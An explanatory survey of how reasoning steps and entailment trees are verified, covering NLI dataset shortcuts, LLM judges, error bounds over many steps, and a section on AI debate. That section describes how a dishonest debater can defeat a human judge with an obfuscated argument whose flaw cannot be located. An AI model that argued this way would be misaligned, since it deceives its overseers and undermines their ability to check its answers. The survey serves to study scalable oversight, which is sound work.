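Many tree-building programs use an NLI classifier to check steps. These classifiers score well on new pairs from the dataset they were trained on, but in 2018 two research groups found that a classifier could get many of the labels right without seeing the premise.

### Labels that the conclusion gives away

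Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, removed every premise from SNLI and trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0 percent of new hypotheses correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3 percent. On MNLI, the classifier scored about 53 percent, compared with 35 percent for the most common label.

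The clues come from the way people wrote the data. Workers saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence for each label. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock, and the workers' sentences, reworded here, were:

- Entailment: The dock has three or more people on it.
- Neutral: The woman sells the sticks to support her family.
- Contradiction: The woman does not accept payment for the sticks.

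People who write many such sentences tend to make the entailed sentence vaguer, add a purpose to the neutral one and put a "not" in the contradiction. A classifier can learn these habits instead of the inference.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test pairs into easy ones, which their premise-free classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4 percent on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. The model probably relied on these habits less than the gap suggests, because pairs with a wrong or disputed label also tend to be in the hard group.

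Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. One was SciTail, whose hypotheses come from science questions like those in EntailmentBank, but the advantage there was small (66.6 percent against 60.0). The classifier found no usable clues on a dataset that gives four captions as premises for each hypothesis, though that dataset's roughly 10,000 examples may have been too few to learn from.

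*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers that see only the hypothesis also do well on pairs written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on the human-written SNLI, which suggests that the models share some patterns in their writing. A step verifier trained on model-written steps could learn these patterns too.

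### Shared words and familiar conclusions

A classifier can also use both sentences and still ignore what they mean. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models accept almost any hypothesis made from the premise's own words. They built a test set called HANS, with 30,000 pairs from templates. In half of them the hypothesis follows, and in the other half it doesn't, as in this pair:

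- Premise: The doctor was paid by the actor.
- Hypothesis: The doctor paid the actor.

Four models trained on MNLI were almost always right on the HANS pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise. On the pairs where it doesn't, they mostly scored below 10 percent, while guessing would score 50. One of the models, BERT, scored about 84 percent on MNLI itself but got none of the HANS pairs right in which two people swap roles, such as "the judge called the lawyer" and "the lawyer called the judge".

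MNLI has few examples that contradict the word-overlap shortcut. Its training set has 2,158 pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words and follows from it, but only 261 in which it reuses them without following. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, most of the models did very well on the test. But in one experiment they left out the passive sentences that entail their hypotheses, and BERT then got all of those wrong. It had apparently learned another shortcut, which was to treat passive sentences as not entailing their hypotheses.

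Large language models have a different weakness, which doesn't come from NLI datasets. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested whether models accept an inference because they already believe its conclusion. They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown. They then replaced its premise with a random one about the same people or things:

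- Original premise: George Bush was the Governor of Texas.
- Random premise: George Bush resided in Texas.
- Hypothesis: George Bush is a politician from Texas.

The hypothesis follows from the original premise but usually not from the random one. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were about twice as likely to wrongly report an entailment when they already classified the hypothesis as true (1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times, respectively). About a tenth of the random premises did entail the hypothesis, so a few of the answers counted as errors were correct.

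The models also used word frequency as a clue. "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "whiskey contains alcohol", but the reverse doesn't hold. Specific phrases such as "consists chiefly of" are usually rarer than general ones such as "contains", so a model can often predict the direction of an entailment from which wording is rarer. The three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly accept an inference when the premise had the rarer wording.

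McKenna and colleagues report that GPT-4 made the same kinds of mistakes. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a possible remedy that makes use of the bias towards familiar facts. The model generates other, factual examples of the same inference, which are then used as extra evidence about the original one.

These scores come from models much weaker than those of 2026, and a current model would probably notice that the doctor and the actor had swapped roles. The preference for familiar conclusions is more worrying because people share it, which is partly why the step about the Moon is easy to accept.

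### Why shortcuts matter more in a proof search

A step verifier usually has to compare several sets of premises for one conclusion. If it relies only on the conclusion, it gives every set the same score, so its scores can't be used to choose among them. The same shortcut scores well on an NLI test because each pair has a different hypothesis.

Word overlap does not help a verifier separate good steps from bad ones either, because both kinds have it. A program that searches a corpus for premises tends to find sentences that resemble the hypothesis, and a model that combines premises tends to reuse their words. When SCSearch concluded that earthquakes change the Earth's surface rapidly, nearly every word came from the premises. A verifier that relies on overlap therefore accepts almost everything. The conclusions also tend to sound true, since the answer options in a test are meant to be plausible.

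Sanders, Weir and Van Durme (2024) ran into a related problem with TV-TREES, a program that builds entailment trees to answer questions about television clips. Their NLI classifier, trained on SNLI and MNLI, tended to ignore negation, so it could accept "she leaves" as support for "she does not leave". They had GPT-3.5 check every inference the classifier accepted.

### A stricter standard for steps

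A verifier is limited by the standard used to label its data. Weir and colleagues thought earlier labels were too lenient, so they replaced the question of whether the reasoning "goes wrong" with scores based on the three criteria from informal logic. Their dataset, RDTE ("recognizing decompositional textual entailment"), has about 1,000 steps, each with two or three premises, that GPT-4 and ChatGPT proposed during TREEWISE searches. The steps are meant to support correct answers, premises of those answers, or the wrong answer that GPT-4 picked as closest to correct.

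Annotators scored each premise from 1 to 5 on three questions:

- Factuality: is the premise true?
- Relevance: would removing it, considered by itself, weaken the support for the conclusion?
- Redundancy: does it add anything to the other premises? (Here 5 means that all of it is new.)

They then scored the whole step from 1 to 5 for sufficiency, using a checklist of more than 30 conditions. These are some of the limits it sets:

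| Flaw in the step | Highest sufficiency score |
|---|---|
| The premises contradict the conclusion | 1 |
| A premise restates the conclusion | 2 |
| Two flaws, such as an irrelevant premise and missing information | 2 |
| A premise scores 2 or lower for factuality or relevance | 3 |
| A gap that a ten-year-old would not fill | 3 |
| A gap that a ten-year-old would fill | 4 |

A step counts as sufficient if it scores 4 or 5. The step about the Moon would get at most 2, because the premise about its orbit is irrelevant and the premises don't rule out the Moon making its own light.

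A valid step can still lose marks for sufficiency if a premise is false. The step from "animals have six legs" to "a rabbit has six legs" is valid, but it can score no higher than 3. Weir and colleagues left out factuality for HotpotQA, since few readers would know an actor's year of birth. A valid step towards a wrong answer could therefore still pass. Under the checklist, annotators also ignore the word "best" when a question asks for the best explanation and the step doesn't mention the other options. A step can then get full marks for "erosion best explains the canyon's width" without comparing erosion with anything else.

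Two annotators agreed on 79 percent of the steps, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.34 in the better of the two earlier collections. The checklist may not fully explain the higher agreement, because the annotators were four of the paper's authors, who had written the checklist together while practising on examples. Crowd workers using the same checklist might agree less.

Only 27 percent of the steps were sufficient. Almost half had at least one irrelevant premise, and 36 percent had a redundant one. In the science questions, 28 percent of the steps had a premise that was not factual. The search generates these steps as raw proposals, many of which will be discarded, so 27 percent is not an estimate for finished trees. A tree-building program depends heavily on its verifier, which had to reject almost three proposals in four.

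### Precision, recall and the choice of judge

A search can usually find another step if its verifier rejects a good one, but a bad step can spoil the whole tree. Weir and colleagues therefore scored verifiers with a measure that gives more weight to precision, the share of accepted steps that are sufficient, than to recall, the share of sufficient steps that the verifier accepts. If *P* is precision and *R* is recall, the general formula is

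F_β = (1 + β²) × *P* × *R* / (β² × *P* + *R*).

With β = 1 this is the ordinary F1 score. With β = 0.5 it is the F0.5 score, 1.25 × *P* × *R* / (0.25 × *P* + *R*). A verifier that accepted every step in RDTE would have a precision of 27 percent, a recall of 100 percent and an F0.5 of about 32 percent.

The main results were:

| Verifier | Science: precision | Science: recall | Science: F0.5 | HotpotQA: F0.5 |
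|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with the scoring guide and examples | 31 | 97 | 36 | 35 |
| Off-the-shelf NLI classifier | 42 | 68 | 45 | 44 |
| Entailer's step scorer | 45 | 68 | 48 | 38 |
| GPT-4 with the scoring guide and examples | 55 | 90 | 59 | 53 |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-4's scores | 68 | 57 | 66 | 56 |

ChatGPT did little better than it would have by accepting every step. GPT-4 was also more lenient than the annotators. The results in the table count a step as accepted only if GPT-4 gave it a 5. When Weir and colleagues also counted its 4s, it accepted every sufficient science step, but about half of the steps it accepted were insufficient.

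RoBERTa, a much smaller model than GPT-4, was trained on GPT-4's scores for about 24,000 further steps in each subject. Training a small model to imitate a larger one is called *distillation*, and it was useful here because a search calls its verifier hundreds of times per question. RoBERTa beat GPT-4 on F0.5 by being stricter. If 27 percent of the science steps are sufficient, as in the whole collection, these figures imply that RoBERTa wrongly accepted about 10 percent of the insufficient steps and GPT-4 about 27 percent. But RoBERTa also rejected 43 percent of the sufficient steps, while GPT-4 rejected only 10 percent. A search with many alternatives can tolerate these rejections, but someone checking a single finished tree might prefer GPT-4, because RoBERTa would reject many sound trees.

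The ranking also depends on whose labels are used. On BaRDa, where most steps count as valid, the off-the-shelf classifier scored 79 and the distilled RoBERTa 72. RoBERTa had learned the stricter standard, so it rejected many steps that BaRDa's annotators had accepted.

### What a better verifier did for TREEWISE

Weir and colleagues tested the practical effect by running TREEWISE with ordinary verifiers, RoBERTa and ChatGPT, and then replacing both with distilled ones. Accuracy on EntailmentBank questions rose from 72.8 to 79.2 percent with WorldTree as the corpus, a gain of about 22 of the 340 questions. It rose from 69.0 to 73.2 percent with Wikipedia as the corpus, and on HotpotQA from 46.1 to 51.3 percent. Chance could account for much of any one of these gains, but it is less likely to have produced all three.

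The trees also got better scores. GPT-4 rated every step by the RDTE standard, and each tree received the score of its worst step. The average rose from 71.6 to 75.2 with WorldTree, and by similar amounts in the other two tests. This is weaker evidence than the gain in accuracy, because the new verifiers were trained on GPT-4's ratings. That training would improve agreement with GPT-4 even if GPT-4 were sometimes wrong.

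A more common way to use a verifier is to have a model write many complete chains of thought and pick the one whose steps score highest. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) tested this with 40 chains per question on nine datasets. The method beat random choice by an average of 12.63 points, with gains ranging from 1.18 points on Strategy, a set of general-knowledge questions, to 25.68 on a symbolic puzzle. Picking the chain that was most predictable to a language model worked almost as well, scoring 1.43 points lower on average.

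### Judging facts and logic separately

RDTE's sufficiency score combines flaws in the premises with flaws in the inference. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) separates the two in REVEAL, a dataset of 3,360 steps from 1,002 chains of thought. Three language models wrote the chains for general-knowledge, sports and estimation questions. Annotators marked whether each step was relevant and whether it introduced a fact, drew an inference or did both. They checked facts against Wikipedia passages and inferences against the earlier steps, assuming for the inferences that any stated facts were true.

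In one of the paper's examples, the chain gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference is correct. Labeling the two separately shows a reader which part needs fixing.

Even with five annotators per item, agreement (alpha) was only 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences. Jacovi and colleagues moved 18 percent of the chains to a separate set because annotators could not agree on at least one step, and tested verifiers on the rest. As with BaRDa, leaving out the disputed items makes the test easier than checking steps in practice.

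The models that wrote the chains were better at inference than at facts. Annotators judged 87.5 percent of the inferences correct, but the passages fully supported only 43.8 percent of the factual steps. Of 40 unsupported steps the researchers examined, 21 were nevertheless true.

Verifiers had the opposite problem, as these scores show (each is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels):

| Verifier | Is the fact supported? | Does the inference follow? |
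|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on NLI data | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| PaLM 2 | 85.9 | 77.6 |

Although far smaller than some of the other models, the NLI classifier was the best at comparing one sentence with one passage. It was the worst at judging inferences from several earlier steps. A well-regarded NLI classifier may therefore be a sensible choice for checking leaf premises but a poor one for checking steps. The classifier tested rejected too many inferences, while the language models accepted too many. The language models' F1 scores were above 85 percent for correct inferences but mostly between 33 and 47 percent for incorrect ones.

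Jacovi and colleagues also compared two ways of judging a whole chain. The model either gave a single verdict on the full chain or judged each step separately, with one bad step enough to reject the chain. Judging each step worked better for all four language models, raising PaLM 2's score from 61.9 to 76.4 and GPT-3's from 35.6 to 71.9. This is some of the most direct support for checking arguments step by step. The advantage may be smaller where most arguments are good, because about 80 percent of these chains were incorrect, and rejecting a chain for one bad step works well when most chains are bad.

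### Judges that are newer, and judges that are weaker

Reasoning models still accept steps because they sound right. *C2-Faith* (2026) altered steps in chains of thought and asked judges to find the changes. When o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, caught a change, its reasoning used phrases such as "does not follow", but when it missed one, it tended to write that the step "directly follows". It missed more changes in steps with procedural words such as "let" and "substitute", and caught more in steps with definite mathematical content such as fractions and sums. This is discouraging for checking arguments in ordinary English, which rarely contain anything a judge can recalculate.

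Long reasoning chains are also hard to check. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) reports that both a language-model judge and an entailment-based checker failed on the long chains in the DeltaBench benchmark. The entailment checker had difficulty with very long chains, and the language model sometimes returned the wrong number of scores. An entailment tree avoids part of this problem because each step names the few premises the verifier needs.

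The evidence on judges weaker than the author is thin but worrying. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) had three small Qwen3 models judge answers from DeepSeek-v3.1, a much larger model, with and without its reasoning. In one set of results, about 36 percent of the answers were correct. From the published figures, one can work out how often each judge accepted right and wrong answers:

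| Judge | Right answers accepted, without and with reasoning | Wrong answers accepted, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% and 99% | 57% and 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86% and 99% | 60% and 92% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% and 99% | 87% and 90% |

The reasoning made the judges accept nearly every answer. For the smallest judge, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 19 percentage points to 8, so it judged better without the reasoning. These judges rated whole answers after reading free-form reasoning. A judge that sees one short step at a time has less reasoning that could mislead it, but the experiment did not test this.

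### What untrained people notice

People without training can misjudge even short inferences. McCoy and colleagues gave part of HANS to 95 crowd workers, who got 76 percent right, while three linguists got 97 percent. Unlike the models, the workers made about as many mistakes on valid pairs as on invalid ones, so shared words probably did not cause their errors. Each pair had one short premise and simple vocabulary, and nobody had written it to deceive.

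Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested longer arguments on 800 crowd workers. Each worker saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted an error in most of the chains, and asked each worker whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The percentages who answered yes were:

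| Chain | Reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5 |
| A necessary premise or step is missing | 39.4 |
| A statement conflicts with another | 69.0 |
| An invented detail | 66.3 |

A missing premise is the flaw that makes a step invalid even when everything in it is true, as in the step about the Moon. Most people missed it. If half of a set of chains had such a gap and the other half had no error, only about 58 percent of the chains that these workers passed would be free of gaps, barely better than the 50 percent expected from passing chains at random.

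Some workers may have thought the missing part was too obvious to mention, which is often a reasonable way to read an argument. Park and colleagues also chose moral questions with pictures because they expected errors to be especially hard to notice there, so detection rates could be higher for single steps about science. Confident wording made workers less likely to report errors. They reported errors in 40.5 percent of the chains that used phrases such as "without doubt", compared with 50.4 percent of those that used words such as "might".

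Models also missed omissions more often than contradictions. Park and colleagues gave the chains to six models that can process images, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The models caught 70 to 94 percent of the contradictions but only 30 to 68 percent of the omissions.

Repeating a check with the same model helps much less than it might appear to. In a further test, the judge checked each chain five times. It caught every contradiction each time, but on average only 28.4 percent of the omissions per attempt. If the attempts had been independent, about 81 percent of the omissions would have been caught at least once. The actual figure was 42 percent, so the judge kept missing the same omissions.

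The wording of the question made a larger difference. A model caught 31 percent of the omissions when asked generally to find errors, and 79 percent when the prompt described the types of error to look for. In both cases, it wrongly flagged 20 percent of the error-free chains. With a prompt that focused on omissions, it caught 90 percent but wrongly flagged 50 percent of the error-free chains. The crowd workers received only the general question. A fairer test of a weak judge would use single steps and give some participants a short list of flaws, such as the one in RDTE.

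## How small gaps add up over many steps

A judge who is good at checking single steps can still accept a bad argument, because a gap that seems harmless in one step may grow as the steps combine. Tafjord and colleagues show a tree that Entailer wrote for a question about what a magnet will stick to. The other options were a wooden table, a plastic cup and a paper plate. Slightly reworded, the tree is:

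- A magnet will stick to a belt buckle.
  - A belt buckle is sometimes magnetic.
    - Belt buckles are made of metal.
    - Metal is sometimes magnetic.
  - Magnets stick to magnetic metals.

The lower step changes the meaning of "sometimes" from some kinds of metal in the leaf to some buckles in the conclusion. The upper step drops the word, although its premises support only "a magnet will sometimes stick to a belt buckle". The buckle is clearly the best of the four options, so the answer is right. But if a copper pipe replaces the buckle, every leaf is still true, and the same two steps lead to the false conclusion that a magnet will stick to a copper pipe.

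Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 of Entailer's failures and found that lost quantifiers and overlooked exceptions explained only 8 percent of them, while proofs that nearly repeated their hypothesis explained 20 percent. But Entailer's trees were at most three steps deep, and longer arguments give more chances for lost quantifiers and overlooked exceptions.

The *sorites* paradox is the extreme case. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap leaves a heap. Repeating that step 9,999 times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Nobody can point to the step that went wrong, and a judge shown any single step would probably accept it.

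### How fast doubt can grow

The uncertainty of a sentence is the probability that it is false. Adams and Levine state a theorem about it: the uncertainty of a deductively valid conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. For premises *A*₁ to *A*ₙ and conclusion *C*,

u(*C*) ≤ u(*A*₁) + … + u(*A*ₙ).

*The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995) explains the theorem with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Laid lengthwise in the box, the matches must overlap by at least 0.7. If the lengths stand for the probabilities of two premises, the overlap is the probability that both are true. A valid conclusion is true whenever both premises are, so its probability is at least 0.7. The same reasoning extends to any number of premises.

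If ten premises each have a probability of 0.95, their uncertainties add up to 0.50, so the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability is only 0.50. If the premises are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The conclusion may be more probable than that, since it could be true for some other reason. With twenty such premises, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

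Adding premises also makes the result less precise, an effect that *Degradation in Probability Logic* describes for several forms of argument. If two premises each have a probability of 0.95, the probability that both are true is between 0.90 and 0.95. With ten such premises, the probability that all are true is between 0.50 and 0.95.

The theorem applies only to valid arguments. Suppose Mary is 90 percent likely to get a higher mark than John in a test, and John is 80 percent likely to get a higher mark than Sue. Mary is then at least 70 percent likely to get a higher mark than Sue. If they are playing tennis instead, Edgington points out, the same two figures put no limit on Mary's chance of beating Sue, because Mary can beat John, John can beat Sue and Sue can still beat Mary. An argument that uses "block" to mean "dim" in one step and "shut out" in the next is like the tennis case.

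One can apply the theorem to an entailment tree by treating each doubtful step as an extra premise of the form "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". The leaves and these extra premises together deductively entail the root, so the doubts about the steps add to the doubts about the leaves. An average EntailmentBank tree has about three steps and five leaves. If each of these eight premises has a probability of 0.95, the root's probability is at least 1 − 8 × 0.05, or 0.60.

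### The minimum rule and the product rule

Programs that build trees combine scores in different ways. NLProofS takes the lowest score and Entailer multiplies the scores. For ten premises at 0.95, the results are far apart:

| Rule | Result | Assumption about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.95 | They coincide as far as possible |
| Product | 0.60 | They are independent |
| Adams's bound | 0.50 | None |

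The minimum gives the right probability that all ten premises are true if, for example, they all come from one report that is either entirely accurate or entirely wrong. Otherwise it overstates that probability. Yang and colleagues describe the minimum as one simple way to score a proof and leave other options for future work.

An author can also raise an argument's score under the minimum rule by cutting it into smaller steps. Splitting a step that scores 0.90 into two that score 0.95 raises the minimum to 0.95, although the argument is no stronger. The product barely changes, at 0.9025. The sorites argument would get a nearly perfect score under the minimum rule, because even its weakest step is nearly perfect.

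Multiplying the step scores requires them to be accurate probabilities, while taking the lowest score only requires them to be in the right order. If a verifier gives each of ten steps a score of 0.95 when each is really 80 percent likely to be valid, the product is 0.60 when it should be about 0.11. The lowest score can therefore be a sensible way to rank proofs of similar length, but it should not be reported as the probability that a proof is sound.

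### A checker's errors over a whole tree

Only 68 percent of the science steps that TREEWISE's distilled verifier accepted were good by the annotators' standard. If errors are independent, the chance that all the steps in a tree of three accepted steps are good is 0.68³, or about 31 percent.

That figure depends on the author of the steps as well as the verifier. Only 27 percent of the steps in the test were good, and the verifier accepted 57 percent of those and about 10 percent of the rest. If an author wrote good steps 90 percent of the time and the verifier's error rates stayed the same, about 98 percent of the accepted steps would be good, and a three-step tree would be valid about 94 percent of the time. But the error rates probably would not stay the same, because a capable author's remaining errors are likely to be harder to spot.

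A verifier is also more likely to reject a valid tree when the tree has more steps. A verifier that accepts 57 percent of good steps would accept every step of a valid three-step tree only about 19 percent of the time. GPT-4, which accepted 90 percent of the good steps, would pass about 73 percent of such trees but would let more bad steps through.

A search gives the checker many chances to accept a bad step. If a checker passes 10 percent of bad steps, the probability that it passes at least one of 20 independent bad candidates is 0.88. TREEWISE proposes about 40 sets of premises for each sentence it tries to prove. When the sentence is true, some of those sets are probably good and can compete with the bad ones. The risk is greatest when the hypothesis is false, because every deductive proof of it must have a false leaf or an invalid step, so the search can succeed only if the checker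 wrongly accepts something.

Search doesn't always do harm. Entailer's accuracy rose slightly when it sampled six candidate steps for the hypothesis and kept the best instead of using the first. But six candidates are few, and the questions were not designed to make it fail.

### When errors are related

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but errors often share a cause, such as a word that the checker interprets incorrectly. The effect on the result depends on where the errors occur.

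If the checker's mistakes tend to fall in the same trees, fewer trees contain a mistake. When a tree has three accepted steps that are each 68 percent likely to be valid, the chance that all three are valid ranges from 4 percent if the errors never coincide to 68 percent if they always do.

The result of a search is less predictable when the checker's errors on different candidates are related. Suppose the checker misjudges either all 20 bad candidates or none of them. It then accepts a bad step in only 10 percent of searches, compared with 88 percent if its errors were independent. But in those searches it accepts every bad candidate, and an author who learns which topics or phrasings cause these errors can use them every time.

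Adding a second checker helps less when both checkers tend to make the same errors. Two checkers that each miss 10 percent of bad steps would together miss only 1 percent if their errors were independent, but still 10 percent if they missed the same steps. Repeated checks by one judge can have the same problem, as with the judge that kept overlooking the same omissions in five attempts.

### Whether accuracy falls as the theory predicts

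Models become less accurate on longer problems, and the drop can be steeper than independent errors would produce. On the CogniLoad puzzles, DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved 97 percent at a length of 20 and 27 percent at a length of 250. If each unit of length carried the same independent risk of error, accuracy at 250 would have been about 68 percent. The risk must have grown with length, perhaps because the model had more to keep track of.

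The iterative ProofWriter got 95.4 percent of one-step proofs right and 87.8 percent of five-step proofs. If errors at each step were independent, its five-step accuracy would have been about 79 percent. The decline may have been smaller because the model handles one inference at a time, and its errors may also have clustered in the same problems.

Both tests use generated problems with exact answers. There is less evidence from ordinary English, although Yang and colleagues found that long proofs remained a major challenge for NLProofS. The comparison gives some support to checking steps separately, since that prevents a long context from distracting the judge. But separate checks can't catch a word whose meaning shifts between steps, because the shift is visible only when the steps are read together.

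### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Some researchers hope to supervise capable AI systems through debate, in which two systems argue about an answer and a human judges. The debaters break a claim into subclaims and follow one branch until it is simple enough for the judge to evaluate. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested this method with human debaters and found that a dishonest debater could get around it by writing a long argument for a false answer. Both sides know that the argument must contain an error, but neither knows where. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*.

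Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but nobody is known to have found them. A dishonest debater claims that there are no such factors, and supports this with two subclaims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number *X*.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above *X*.

At least one subclaim is false, but an honest opponent who could always tell which one could also factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep dividing each range into smaller ones, nearly all of which contain no factor. A judge who checks a few at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

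Barnes and Christiano admit that this argument looks suspicious, because it replaces an easy question with a hard one. They were more worried by the problem in debates about physics, where dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. One honest argument already had around 30 nodes when less than half of its tree had been written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident about a leaf to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Adams's theorem shows why the judge needs so much confidence: if each of 30 premises has a probability of 0.99, the conclusion is only guaranteed a probability of at least 0.70.

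In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is probably free of errors and the other says probably isn't. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust such an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up unless it has many flaws. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. Their post shows through examples that people can write obfuscated arguments, but it doesn't measure how often models would.

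### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. A *prover* breaks the claim into subclaims, and an *estimator* assigns probabilities to them. The prover then picks a subclaim and states whether its estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until a human judges the last one. The prover gains reward in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the direction correctly, and loses reward in the same proportion if it didn't.

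Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the main claim to hold, and both sides know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator can give each subclaim a probability of 0.9 and the main claim a probability of 0. These estimates are consistent, because ten uncertainties of 0.1 add up to 1. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and says that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing.

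The estimator could treat a true argument in the same way, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues require an honest argument to be *stable*. If the chance of error in each subclaim is at most ε, the chance that these errors change the main answer must be at most ρ × ε. A small ρ means a stable argument. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that most studies did. Overturning the claim requires discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. But if a conclusion needs all *q* of its premises, ρ equals *q*, and the condition gives the same sum as Adams's bound. Entailment steps need all their premises, so the method is poorly suited to trees with many premises per step.

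Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover wins against any estimator if its argument is stable and it can answer every subclaim in it. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator wins on average with comparable computing effort, even if the argument is unstable. The method is therefore cautious and rejects true arguments that are unstable.

The proof has important limits:

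- The second result holds on average over many questions, not for each one.
- The estimator's effort grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, so that number has to stay small.
- The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure it uses to construct one needs access to the true answers, so nobody can run it.
- Human judgment in the final round counts as correct.

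A July 2026 revision also reports that the main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability. The revised definition fixes the error. The paper contains no experiments with language models, so it remains open whether training would produce estimators this good.

### Statistical guarantees for whole chains

Another approach measures how often whole chains go wrong, without assuming anything about how errors in the steps are related. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to set a cutoff. According to *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), Mohri and Hashimoto applied it to language models by splitting an answer into claims and removing those with low confidence scores.

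Suppose someone has labelled the claims in 99 answers and wants a 90 percent guarantee. For each answer, they find the lowest cutoff that would have removed every false claim. They sort the 99 cutoffs from lowest to highest and use the 90th. For a new answer of the same kind, there is at least a 90 percent chance that all the claims left after applying this cutoff are true.

Removing individual claims works for a biography, where each fact can stand alone, but not for a proof. Removing "eruptions block sunlight" from the eruption tree would leave the hypothesis without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning by requiring the remaining claims to be supported by what comes before them. This assumes that the dependencies between claims are known, which *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* criticizes because that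 information may be unavailable in practice. An entailment tree includes these dependencies, though its author may have gotten them wrong.

The guarantee is also an average over questions. A method that is right 90 percent of the time overall could be right 99 percent of the time on easy questions and far less often on hard ones. The guarantee assumes that new chains resemble the labelled ones, as if drawn at random from the same pool. A model that tries many chains until one passes the cutoff breaks this assumption, unless the labelled chains came from the same kind of search. Someone also has to label the examples correctly, which a weak judge may be unable to do.

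### Separate trees for the same claim

Another defence is to ask for several trees that share no premises, such as the ash and lava trees for the claim that eruptions can kill plants. Suppose each tree has three leaves, each leaf has a 0.95 probability of being true, and all the steps are deductively valid. If the errors are independent, each tree has about a 14 percent chance of containing a false leaf, but the chance that both do is only about 2 percent.

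A second tree may add nothing if it isn't independent of the first. The probability that all the leaves of one tree are true could be as low as 0.85. If the other tree fails in exactly the same cases, the two together still guarantee only 0.85. Two trees from one model, with leaves from one textbook and steps approved by one checker, could easily fail together. A second tree is worth more if it comes from a different author and relies on different sources.

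## Entailment trees after chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning models (2022 to 2026)

EntailmentWriter learned to build trees from EntailmentBank's human-written examples, which took about 600 paid hours to produce. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a much cheaper way to get written reasoning. They put a few worked examples in a language model's prompt, each with a question, a few sentences of reasoning and the answer. The model then answered new questions in the same style, without further training. Eight handwritten examples were enough for most of their maths tests.

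Chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Outside mathematics, it helped PaLM get 75.6 percent right on StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, above the previous best of 69.4 percent, but PaLM gained very little on another commonsense test. Only models with about 100 billion parameters or more benefited. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly.

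Wei and colleagues found that reasoning improved accuracy only when the model wrote it before the answer. When the reasoning came after, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. EntailmentWriter and NLProofS receive the answer at the start, so their trees could not improve it. Anyone who mainly wanted correct answers therefore had little reason to keep collecting trees.

Chain of thought gave up the fixed structure and the list of premises for each step. One of the worked examples asks whether a pear would sink in water. The reasoning is that a pear's density is about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, which is less than water's, so it would float. As an entailment tree, this might be:

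- A pear floats in water.
  - A pear is less dense than water.
    - A pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre.
    - Water has a density of about 1 gram per cubic centimetre.
  - Things that are less dense than water float in it.

The original leaves out the density of water and the rule about floating. These gaps are easy to notice here, but such gaps are harder to notice in a chain of thirty sentences.

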